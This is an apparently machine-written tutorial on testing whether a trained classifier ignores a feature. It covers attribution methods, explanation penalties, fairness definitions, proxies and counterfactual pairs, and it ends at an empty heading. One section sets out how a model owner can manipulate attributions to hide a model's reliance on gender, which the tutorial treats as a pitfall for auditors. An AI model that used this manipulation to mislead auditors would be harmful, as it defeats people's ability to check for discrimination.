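# How to test whether a trained model ignores an input feature

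## Why a low attribution score does not settle the question

A trained model maps an input, such as an X-ray or a loan application, to an output, such as the probability of pneumonia or default. A feature is a part or property of the input, such as a column in a table, a region of an image, or a concept like the sentiment of a text. Some features should not affect the output. A hospital's mark on an X-ray has nothing to do with the patient's lungs, and the law may forbid a lender from considering an applicant's sex. Whoever deploys the model then needs to test whether it ignores the feature.

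Models often use such features because they help predict the label in the training data, which researchers call shortcut learning. In ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion images, about half of the non-cancerous images contain a coloured patch. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary network on this collection. It correctly classified 96.5% of the non-cancerous images with a patch, but only 55.9% of those without one. The gap suggests that the network treats the patch as a sign of a harmless lesion, but it is not proof, because the images with patches also tend to show the lesion at a smaller scale, and Heo and colleagues think this may make them easier to classify.

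A common next step is to compute an attribution, a score for how much a feature contributed to one prediction. A near-zero score for the patch does not show that the model ignores it.

### Gradients and the penalties built on them

The simplest attribution is the gradient. For a model $f$ and a feature $x_j$, it is $\partial f/\partial x_j$, the rate at which the output changes when $x_j$ changes by a tiny amount and every other input stays fixed. Computing it takes about as much work as making a prediction.

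Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned the gradient into a training method. A person marks the features that the model should ignore, and training then minimizes this loss:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the model's predicted probability for that class. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the model should ignore feature $d$ of example $n$ and 0 otherwise, so the term grows with the squared gradient on those features only. The last term, weight decay, keeps the parameters $\theta$ small, which makes the function smoother. Penalizing attribution on unwanted features in this way during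 training is called explanation regularization.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Without the penalty, their network scored 55% on the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. With the penalty, it matched that baseline. This accuracy on squares of random shade is much stronger evidence than the low gradients alone, because Ross and colleagues warn that gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary, the border between inputs that the model puts in different classes.

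Integrated gradients are an attempt to do better. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, add up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

The integrated gradients of all the features sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. If the output never depends on $x_j$, both the gradient and the integrated gradient of $x_j$ are zero for every input. But a low score on particular inputs does not show that the model ignores $x_j$.

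### Zero slope at the data

Take a model with two inputs, where $x_2$ records a hospital mark (0 for absent, 1 for present):

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+3x_2^2-2x_2^3$$

The slope of $f$ in $x_2$ is $6x_2(1-x_2)$, which is zero at $x_2=0$ and $x_2=1$. Every training example has one of these two values, so a penalty on the gradient of $f$ would be zero on the whole training set, even though adding the mark raises the output by 1.

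Integrated gradients with a baseline of $x_2=0$ detect this on marked images, which get a score of 1. Unmarked images get a score of 0, although adding the mark would change their output by just as much. A small change to the model easily hides the dependence from both methods. If $16x_2^2(1-x_2)^2$ replaces the two terms in $x_2$, the gradient and the integrated gradient are zero on every training example, but a half-faded mark ($x_2=0.5$) raises the output by 1. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the definition of ignoring a feature covers half-faded marks.

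Training can produce functions like these. Heo and colleagues fitted a three-layer network to points in a plane, aiming to make it ignore the vertical coordinate. A model that ignores this coordinate has vertical decision boundaries. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary was close to vertical at every training point but curved between them, so moving a point up or down could change its class. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

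Theorem 1 of Heo and colleagues gives a reason for the case of Gaussian-process regression, a method that starts from a probability distribution over smooth functions and updates it on data. They supply the training labels and the constraint that the slope in the unwanted feature is zero at every training point, then derive a lower bound on how much the output changes when that feature shifts. The bound shrinks towards zero only if the functions are very smooth, meaning that they vary slowly over long distances. Elementary calculus shows a similar dependence on smoothness. If the slope starts at zero and can change at a rate of at most $M$, a shift of $\delta$ changes the output by at most $M\delta^2/2$, which is a useful guarantee only when $M$ is small.

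The theorem does not cover neural networks, but it fits what Heo and colleagues saw in them. Weight decay smooths a network in all directions, including useful ones. On the skin lesions, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on non-cancerous images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered it on cancerous images from 79.6% to 63.2%. A low score on a feature can mean that the model has small gradients on every part of the input. In a harder version of Decoy MNIST, where the decoy fills half the image, the penalty reduced the typical gradient on the decoy to just 0.0023, but the gradient on the digit also shrank, and the decoy's was still about a quarter of its size.

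More recent evidence suggests that attributions are easier to change than behaviour. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added three types of shortcut: a coloured square, a background that matched the class, and a tint over the whole image. Penalties on attribution raised the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy on images with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points on average, even with the penalty strength that did best on those same images. Training with everything except the clothing masked out raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, had already found no strong correspondence between corrected attributions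 and better generalization. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, likewise treats attribution penalties as no replacement for testing whether an attribution matches the model's behaviour.

### Models with a chosen explanation

A model's owner can also deliberately lower a feature's attribution score while the model still uses the feature. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) describes a bank whose loan model puts a weight of 0.9 on gender (coded 1 for men and −1 for women) and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant, the bank can add a thousand times this quantity to the model's score without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1000 on tax. An attribution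 that multiplies each weight by the input's value makes the decision appear to depend only on income and tax, but switching an applicant's gender still changes the model's score by 1.8.

Anders and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that real inputs lie on a surface with $d$ dimensions inside a space of $D$ dimensions, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$. This is a standard assumption for images, since almost all arrangements of pixels look like noise. Training determines the model's outputs on the surface but not its slopes in directions away from it. So for any model with bounded slopes and any target explanation, there is a second model that gives identical outputs on the data and has gradients that match the target with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$.

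Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers to copy an original network's outputs while producing attributions shaped like the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single manipulated network produced the false attributions for gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients.

Most developers don't intend to deceive anyone, but explanation regularization uses the same kind of loss that Anders and colleagues minimized. One term covers the outputs, and the other pulls the attributions towards a target, which in explanation regularization is zero on the unwanted features. This loss doesn't require the model to stop using those features to reach the target. A partial remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that runs along the data surface, which Anders and colleagues found much harder to manipulate. This requires estimating the surface first, which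 took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

### Same attribution, different response

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem goes beyond contrived models. Its main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete here means that the scores sum to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, have both properties.

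If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, then by linearity the score of $x_j$ depends only on its own function $f_j$. By completeness, the score must equal $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the baseline. The score therefore doesn't determine the shape of $f_j$ around $x_j$. Whether $f_j$ is flat or steep there, changing its values farther away can shift the baseline average enough to give the score any value, including zero.

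Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a user who sees only the score cannot be sure of doing better than chance at telling whether the output responds to the feature. The result holds when the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood being tested and the class of models is rich enough to include ones that behave differently there but receive the same score, as is true of ordinary neural networks. It does not apply to linear models or to the plain gradient, which reliably detects the effect of a sufficiently small change.

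This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and compared the network's response with the attribution. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were no better than chance on images.

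### Penalizing the slope in a neighbourhood

If the slope at the training points is too little information, a natural repair is to control it around them as well. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, do this with a method they call R4. In place of the gradient at each training point, R4 penalizes the largest gradient on the unwanted features that occurs anywhere within a distance $\epsilon$, where only those features may move:

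$$\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\big\|\,m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\,\big\|$$

Here $m$ marks the unwanted features and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. If this maximum is at most $\delta^*$, moving the unwanted features by up to $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most $\delta^*\epsilon$, by the mean value theorem. The penalty for the cubic function above is no longer zero, since its slope is 0.54 at $x_2=0.1$.

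Finding the exact maximum is intractable for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways. Two variants, one using random samples and the other a gradient-based search, can underestimate the maximum. The third, Cert-R4, computes a guaranteed upper limit by passing intervals of values through the network. The table gives percent accuracy on the worst-performing group of test examples, averaged over runs. Decoy DERM contains skin images with coloured squares. In the leaf images, the unwanted feature is the background.

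| Dataset | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4 | 85.4 | 94.7 |
| Decoy DERM | 48.4 | 68.3 | 78.1 |
| ISIC skin lesions | 51.7 | 63.0 | 71.5 |
| Plant leaves | 52.5 | 64.8 | 82.3 |

The gains are large, although some of the figures vary a lot between runs (the gradient penalty on plant leaves has a standard deviation of 20.6 points). Ghitu and colleagues also found that with the older penalties, the share of training images with annotations made little difference to accuracy when weight decay was held constant. They suspect that weight decay was responsible for much of the improvement, as one would expect from Theorem 1 of Heo and colleagues.

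The guarantee holds only within the distance $\epsilon$, so a function that is flat near 0 and near 1 but climbs steeply in between can satisfy it and still depend on the feature. It also covers only the features that someone has marked, and a model that loses one shortcut may rely more on another. The interval limits become loose in large networks. Ghitu and colleagues report no Cert-R4 results for their largest image model or for text, and Cert-R4's accuracy fell quickly when they changed the size of the smaller networks.

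### Intervening on the feature

The alternative is to intervene, which means setting an input, a hidden value or the training data to a chosen value and observing the result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the crudest version, which is to run the model many times with different values of the feature. In one of their examples, the feature is a watermark of ten pixels, and the model's output can change no faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are then enough to detect, with over 90% probability, that a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, and the test never detects a response in a model that has none.

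Interventions take computing time, and they also require someone to decide what to put in the feature's place. Ross and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer gradients, which need no replacement value. The choice is trivial for a column that holds 0 or 1, but much harder for the background of a photograph or the sentiment of a review, where a careless replacement creates an input unlike any the model was trained on.

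The available tests differ mainly in where they intervene. Some act on single inputs. The tester swaps the feature and compares predictions, searches for the input where a swap changes the prediction most, or tries to prove that no swap changes it. Other tests remove, repaint or shuffle the feature across a whole test set. A third group works on the data, either by deleting the feature and retraining the model or by comparing datasets in which the feature's link to the label differs. A fourth group works inside the network, by erasing the feature from a hidden layer or tracing its effect through hidden units.

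## What it can mean to ignore a feature

A radiologist who asks that a pneumonia model ignore the hospital's mark could mean any of four things. The first is functional independence, which means that the output stays the same when someone edits only the mark. The second is counterfactual invariance, which means that the output would be the same if the patient had gone to another hospital. The third is that outputs have the same distribution for marked and unmarked images. The fourth is that the model doesn't use a proxy, another input that carries the same information as the mark. A model can satisfy some of these claims and violate others, so a tester has to decide which claim to check before choosing a test.

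### Five test models

Five small models make the differences concrete. Each gives an X-ray a score, and a higher score means that pneumonia is more likely. The label Y is 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for the rest, and each value covers half of the images. The models can read four inputs, all of which are 0 or 1:

- R is a true sign of the disease, such as a shadow on the lung. It matches Y in 80% of images.
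- S is the hospital's mark. It matches Y in 90% of images, because one of two hospitals treats most of the pneumonia patients.
- P is a second trace of the hospital, such as the way its scanner crops the image. In the data, P always equals S.
- C is a rare context, such as a pacemaker. It is present in 1 image in 1,000 and independent of everything else.

Among patients with the same diagnosis, R and S are independent. S predicts the label better than R does, so training for accuracy alone rewards a model that uses S.

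| Model | Score | Score when P = S, as in the data |
|---|---|---|
| A | R | R |
| B | R, but S when C is present | R, but S when C is present |
| C | R + P | R + S |
| D | R + S − P | R |
| E | R + max(S, P) | R + S |

The name "model C" does not refer to the context C. Models A and D give the same score as each other on every image in the data, as do models C and E. Model B's score differs from model A's only when the context is present and R and S disagree, which happens in 26 of 100,000 images.

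### Functional independence

A model $f$ is functionally independent of S if

$$f(s,v)=f(s',v)\quad\text{for all values } s,s' \text{ of S and all values } v \text{ of the other inputs.}$$

Models A and C satisfy this, since neither formula contains S. Model B violates it when context C is present. Model D violates it everywhere, because adding the mark always raises its score by 1. Model E violates it only when P is 0.

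The definition covers combinations of inputs that never occur, such as an image with the mark but without the second trace. Such an image is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike any in the training data. Restricting the definition to real images would not help, because no two real images differ only in S, so every model would pass, including D.

The same problem arises whenever some inputs reveal another. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives an example from a set of German credit records in which no single woman wanted a car loan. A rule that approves single car buyers therefore makes the same decisions on these records as a rule that approves single male car buyers, but only the second rule depends on gender. The paper proves that such a pair of rules exists whenever the data contain a proxy. Models A and D are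 one such pair, and models C and E are another.

Sonna and Grastien conclude that when such constraints exist, functional independence is an inadequate definition of an unbiased decision. Under the definition they propose instead, an explanation of a decision can be discriminatory without mentioning gender if all the real people it covers have the same gender.

### Counterfactual invariance

If a film had been a romance instead of a comedy, a review of it would name different actors. Someone who wants a model to predict star ratings without regard to genre therefore cares about more than one word of the review. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a definition that covers such cases. Let $Z$ be the thing that should not matter, and let $X(z)$ be the input that would have arisen if $Z$ had been $z$, with all else fixed. Counterfactual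 invariance then requires a predictor $f$ to give the same output whichever two values $z$ and $z'$ the tester compares:

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z')).$$

Exceptions are allowed only if their total probability is zero. Unlike functional independence, this definition lets the other parts of the input that $Z$ affects change along with it.

The tester has to decide what $Z$ is and what it causes. Suppose $Z$ is the hospital. If the patient had gone to the other hospital, S and P would both be different, but R and C would be the same because they are facts about the patient. Model A passes. Model C fails on every image because P changes, although it never reads the mark. Model E also fails on every image, and model B fails on the 1 image in 1,000 with the context C. Model D passes because the changes in S and P cancel out.

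If $Z$ is only the mark itself, which a technician might have forgotten to add, then P stays the same. Counterfactual invariance then gives the same results as functional independence: A and C pass, and the others fail.

Model D is an unusual case. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those that read nothing $Z$ affects. The exceptions have measure zero, so a causal model with randomly drawn probabilities has no chance of being one. Model D is invariant only because P always equals S. If P had the opposite value to S in 1% of images, switching the hospital would change model D's score by 2 on those images. Preprocessing can also break the cancellation. If a team strips the mark from all new images, S becomes 0 and the score becomes R − P, which depends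 on the hospital.

Counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute such as sex is called counterfactual fairness. The theorem implies that if sex affects every recorded fact about a person, then in almost all such causal models the only counterfactually fair predictor is one that gives everyone the same output.

Identical output is too strict a requirement for a language model, because its replies vary even when the prompt stays the same. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) instead requires similar behaviour on whatever matters for the task when prompts differ only in the demographic information they express. Its training method compares scores from a reward model, a second model that rates the quality of replies. Two replies can differ in an important way and still get the same score, so equal scores are weaker evidence than equal behaviour.

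### Equal output distributions

A tester who cannot produce counterfactual images can still compare the model's outputs for marked and unmarked images. Ignoring the mark then means that $f(X)$ is statistically independent of S, which fairness researchers call demographic parity.

Model A fails it. R is 1 in 74% of marked images (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 26% of unmarked ones, because the hospital that uses the mark has sicker patients. The other four models fail too. So a model can be functionally independent of the mark and counterfactually invariant to the hospital, and still give the two hospitals very different scores. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) similarly warns that a predictor that never reads a protected attribute can still violate demographic parity if the attribute affects the inputs it does read.

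Comparing patients with the same diagnosis removes the difference for model A. Given Y, R is independent of S, so models A and D satisfy the conditional version, which researchers call equalized odds. Model B narrowly fails this condition, since among patients with pneumonia its score is 1 for 80.02% of marked images and 79.92% of unmarked ones. In models C and E, the mean scores of marked and unmarked images still differ by 1. Veitch and colleagues show that the causal structure of the data determines which version an invariant model must satisfy.

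A model's outputs can have the same distribution for every value of a feature even if changing the feature would change every individual output. In an example from Fawkes and Evans, $Z$ and $U$ are independent fair coins, and the output is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The output is 1 half of the time for either value of $Z$, but changing $Z$ alone flips every output. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits the share of outputs that would change.

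Some researchers have hoped for a closer link. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that a trivial modification turns any algorithm with demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, answers with a counterexample. Suppose that test results follow a normal distribution in each of two groups, with mean $\mu_A$ and standard deviation $\sigma_A$ in group $A$. A model outputs each person's result relative to their own group:

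$$\hat Y=\frac{X-\mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

This output has the same distribution in both groups. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the results that the same person would get as a member of each group. If $\rho=1$, everyone keeps their relative position and the model is invariant. If $\rho=0$, someone at the top of one group could have been anywhere in the other. We cannot determine $\rho$ from data, because we never observe the same person's result in both groups. Silva accepts that parity can imply counterfactual fairness under strong causal assumptions, but the conclusion then depends on those assumptions and not on parity alone.

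### Observing an input and setting it

We observe S when we compare marked with unmarked images, and we set S when we edit the mark. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this distinction to criticize the theory behind the attribution method SHAP. For each combination of features it considers, SHAP needs values for the missing features. The original theory draws these values from their distribution given the features that are present.

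Janzing and colleagues apply this to the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are fair coins that always agree. Before either value is known, the expected output is 1/2. If both values are 1, learning $x_2$ first raises the expected output to 1, because $x_1$ must equal $x_2$. Learning $x_2$ after $x_1$ changes nothing. The score of $x_2$ is the average of these two effects, 1/4, even though the function doesn't use $x_2$.

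Their solution is to separate the true features of an object from the inputs that someone feeds to the algorithm. The true features may cause one another in complicated ways, but the inputs alone cause the output. Setting a group of inputs $X_T$ to chosen values $x_T$ leaves the remaining inputs $X_{\bar T}$ with their usual joint distribution, so the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_T=x_T)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})],$$

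where $do$ marks an intervention. Under this rule, $x_2$ gets a score of zero.

The two readings give very different results in the five test models. The table shows the difference in mean score between S = 1 and S = 0. In the last column, S and P change together, as they would if the hospital were switched.

| Model | Observing S | Setting S alone | Setting S and P together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
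| B | 0.481 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| C | 1.48 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.48 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1.48 | 0.5 | 1 |

Observation alone makes model A look dependent on the mark. Setting S alone shows no dependence in model A, but it also shows none in model C, which depends on the hospital through P.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply to Janzing and colleagues that neither method is right in general. They trained a model on loan records to predict default, then lowered each applicant's predicted risk by changing as many as ten features to their average values, starting with those with the highest attribution. The risk fell much faster when the attributions came from interventions. An applicant wants to know what would change this model's decision, and changing an input that the model doesn't read has no effect on it.

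Chen and colleagues got the opposite result with gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. They found more of the 40 genes with attributions from conditioning, because these also gave credit to genes that the model had dropped. Here the researcher uses the model only to answer a question about biology.

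Whether a model ignores a feature is a question about the model, which is a reason to test it by intervening on the inputs. But Chen and colleagues also note the standard objection that breaking the links between inputs means running the model on impossible data points. Model D's difference of 1 in the middle column comes entirely from images in which the mark and the second trace disagree. A tester who expects such images, perhaps because a new hospital will copy the mark but use a different scanner, should count that difference as a failure, while one who is sure they will never occur has less reason to.

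Conditioning can also be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years without giving it body mass index. Conditioning still gave credit to body mass index, because it correlates with inputs such as waist circumference. They suggest that this could reveal that a model implicitly relies on a sensitive feature its developers left out. But conditioning would raise the same suspicion about model A.

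### Use of proxies

Developers often first try removing a protected attribute from the inputs. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that this does not work because other inputs, such as the name on a résumé or a combination of websites visited, also encode the attribute.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, show how easily a trained model can switch from a feature to its proxies. They trained a small neural network on Adult, a dataset of US census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then continued training with a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs with sex set to each of its two values:

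$$\alpha\,\big|f(x\mid do(\text{sex}=1))-f(x\mid do(\text{sex}=0))\big|$$

Because this compares actual outputs, a flat slope at the data points cannot satisfy it in the way that it satisfies a gradient penalty.

After 200 more batches of training, the network's output no longer depended on the sex column. Its accuracy was unchanged, and its predictions matched the original ones on more than 98% of the test data. The gap between men and women in the average predicted probability of a high income shrank only from 0.193 to 0.184. Attribution had moved to marital status and to relationship, a column whose values include "husband" and "wife". The network had become much like model C, which is functionally independent of the feature but uses another input to the same effect.

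The attributions of the two proxies rose while the predictions hardly changed, which is stronger evidence of this than the remaining gap between hospitals. The gap alone does not prove it, since model A has one too.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between proxy capacity (how well an input reveals a protected characteristic) and proxy use (how far that input drives the predictions). A photograph of a face reveals skin colour, but a model that takes the photograph as input need not use that information. The paper argues that the clearest cases of direct discrimination by proxy under EU law require both capacity and use.

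Capacity can be measured without the model. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for lenders that looks for the range of an input's values in which members of a group are most concentrated. An average measure such as correlation can miss an input that is usually uninformative but has one value that only group members ever have. A fixed cutoff, such as 95% membership, would also be unfair to small groups. For a group that makes up half the population, membership odds must rise by a factor of 19 to reach it, but for a group of 3% they must rise by a factor of about 614. Sharma therefore fixes the factor $B$ and derives the cutoff from the group's share $\pi$ of the population:

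$$T=\frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

In the running example, seeing R = 1 multiplies the odds that an image has the mark by about 2.8, and seeing P = 1 makes the mark's presence certain. These figures are the same for all five models because the test doesn't depend on how a model uses its inputs.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, combine capacity and use in one definition. They treat the model as a program, cut out one intermediate computation and call its result $U$. The program has proxy use of $Z$ if two conditions hold:

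- $U$ is a proxy for $Z$. In the strict version, each determines the other.
- $U$ influences the output, so some change in $U$ alone, with the other inputs fixed, changes the output.

Requiring a proxy and the feature to predict each other prevents false alarms. For example, a full X-ray reveals the hospital, but the hospital does not determine the X-ray, so a model that reads the image is not automatically using a proxy for the hospital.

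For imperfect proxies, Datta and colleagues replace the two conditions with thresholds. They measure association by normalized mutual information,

$$d(U,Z)=1-\frac{H(U\mid Z)+H(Z\mid U)}{H(U,Z)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 if $U$ and $Z$ are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the probability that the output changes when $U$ takes the value it has for another randomly chosen person. In model C, P has an association of 1 with the mark and an influence of 0.5. In model A, R also has an influence of 0.5, and its association with the mark is about 0.09. A tester who set the association threshold at 0.05 would therefore accuse model A of using a proxy.

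This definition catches cases that a comparison of output distributions misses. A companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), describes a bank that infers race from zip codes and offers loans to white applicants. To hide the pattern, the bank also makes offers to people with little interest in a loan. The offers are then unrelated to race, but the program still contains an intermediate result that reveals race and affects who gets an offer.

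Finding such a result requires access to the program, and Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on input-output behaviour can meet four plausible requirements. First, a model that reads $Z$ and responds to it uses $Z$. Second, a model that uses $Z$ still uses it after one of its inputs is replaced with a computation that always matches that input on the data. Third, adding an input that the model ignores does not change whether the model uses $Z$. Fourth, a model whose inputs are all independent of $Z$ cannot be using $Z$.

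Now let $X$ and $Z$ be independent fair coins, and let $Y=X\oplus Z$, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The model $Y\oplus Z$ responds to $Z$, so it uses $Z$. Replacing $Y$ with $X\oplus Z$ gives $X\oplus Z\oplus Z$, which is just $X$. By the second and third requirements this model still uses $Z$, but by the last it cannot. Model D behaves the same way, because replacing P with S turns R + S − P into R.

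Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by defining proxy use in terms of the program's text. The drawback is that two programs that compute the same function can get different verdicts. Their detection method handles decision trees, random forests and linear models, whose intermediate results are easy to list.

A decision tree trained on the Adult data to predict income without the marital status column used relationship status, which is nearly the same information. Retraining without that column too produced a tree with a different proxy for marital status, which combined age, sex and capital losses. A list of forbidden columns would have had to include all three.

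Some proxies are legitimate. In another test by Datta and colleagues, a model that predicted which students would get poor grades used short study time, which was a proxy for alcohol consumption. They considered this acceptable because study time is plainly relevant to grades, a judgement their method leaves to a person.

### Which claims each model satisfies

In this table, "counterfactual invariance" means that the output stays the same when the hospital is switched, and "equal distributions" means that the distributions are equal among patients with the same diagnosis. Without the same-diagnosis condition, all five models would fail in the third column.

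| Model | Functional independence of S | Counterfactual invariance | Equal distributions given Y | No use of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: R | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B: R, but S when C is present | no | no | no | yes |
| C: R + P | yes | no | no | no |
| D: R + S − P | no | yes | yes | no |
| E: R + max(S, P) | no | no | no | no |

The last column counts only proxies other than the mark itself, and it treats R as medical evidence even though R is weakly associated with the mark. Datta and colleagues also count direct use of the feature, so model B would fail their strict definition, but its influence is only 0.0005, so it would pass under any practical threshold. Model D fails in the last column because P influences its formula, even though S cancels that influence on every real image.

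## Swapping the feature and comparing predictions

The most direct way to check whether a model ignores a feature is to change the feature in a real input and see whether the prediction changes. The tester needs only the model's outputs, so this works even on a model that someone else owns. The hard part is changing the feature without changing anything else in the input.

### The procedure

1. Draw $n$ inputs at random from the kind of data on which the model will run.
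2. Copy each input and give the feature a different value in the copy. The original and the copy form a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in the feature and in what it causes.
3. Run the unchanged model on both.
4. Summarize the differences between the outputs.

Write $x_i^1$ for the version of input $i$ with the hospital's mark and $x_i^0$ for the version without it. The usual summaries are

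$$\begin{aligned}
\text{flip rate}&=\frac1n\sum_i \mathbf 1\big[f(x_i^1)\neq f(x_i^0)\big]\\
\text{mean absolute change}&=\frac1n\sum_i \big|f(x_i^1)-f(x_i^0)\big|\\
\text{mean signed change}&=\frac1n\sum_i \big(f(x_i^1)-f(x_i^0)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the output differs. Testers often compute it from decisions, which can hide changes in the underlying score. Swapping the mark changes model D's score, R + S − P, in every pair. But if the hospital calls back everyone with a score of at least 1, the decision changes in only 74% of pairs.

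The mean signed change shows whether the feature raises or lowers the output on average, but opposite effects cancel. If the mark raises the score by 0.2 for men and lowers it by 0.2 for women, and half of the patients are men, the mean signed change is zero even though the mark changes every patient's score by 0.2.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports flips and harmful flips separately. A flip is harmful if the person was rejected but would have advanced with different protected attributes. On the Adult census data, 8.0% of decisions flipped when three protected attributes changed, but only 0.9% were harmful. Most flips involved people who advanced but would have been rejected with the attributes changed. On COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, 2.7% of decisions flipped, and nearly all of these were harmful.

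Because increases and decreases cancel in the signed change, random variation in the outputs averages out of it, but not out of the flip rate or the mean absolute change. A language model whose answers vary between runs will produce flips even if the tester changes nothing, so a flip rate needs a baseline. One option is a sham edit, which runs the editing procedure with a setting that should leave the input unchanged. *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which edits recordings of patients' vital signs, requires the upper ends of the confidence intervals for both the flip rate and the mean absolute change in probability to stay below 5% under a sham edit.

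### Making the pairs

To swap a feature in a table, the tester overwrites its column. Even this can create strange records. In the Adult data, changing only the sex column can produce a record that lists sex as female and relationship as husband.

The simplest method for text is a template with a slot. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) tests a search system that looks for experienced people in 33 professions, using 120 pairs of names and 14 short professional profiles with a slot for the name. Nothing changes except the name, but the test covers only the sentences someone thought to write. People can also edit real texts by hand, which is slow. Language models can rewrite thousands of texts, but someone has to check that each rewrite removed the feature and kept the rest of the meaning.

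For images, pasting in the feature gives the cleanest pairs. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, pasted a copyright tag into the corner of face photographs and made its opacity depend on whether the person was smiling. They did this to create training data with a known shortcut, but pasting also works for testing. The tester knows exactly which pixels changed and can try any opacity, including the half-faded marks that gradients at the data points miss. Removing a mark already in the image is harder, because the tester has to fill the gap.

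Pasting does not work for a property that affects the whole image, such as the sex of a face. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, changed this property with InstructPix2Pix, an image generator that follows written instructions. Five people judged whether each edit had changed the right facial characteristics and left the others alone. Jung and colleagues kept only the pairs of original and edited images that at least three of the five accepted. These were 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and 144 of 632 from another collection. A second panel found that the sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs that were kept.

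### Edits that change too much or too little

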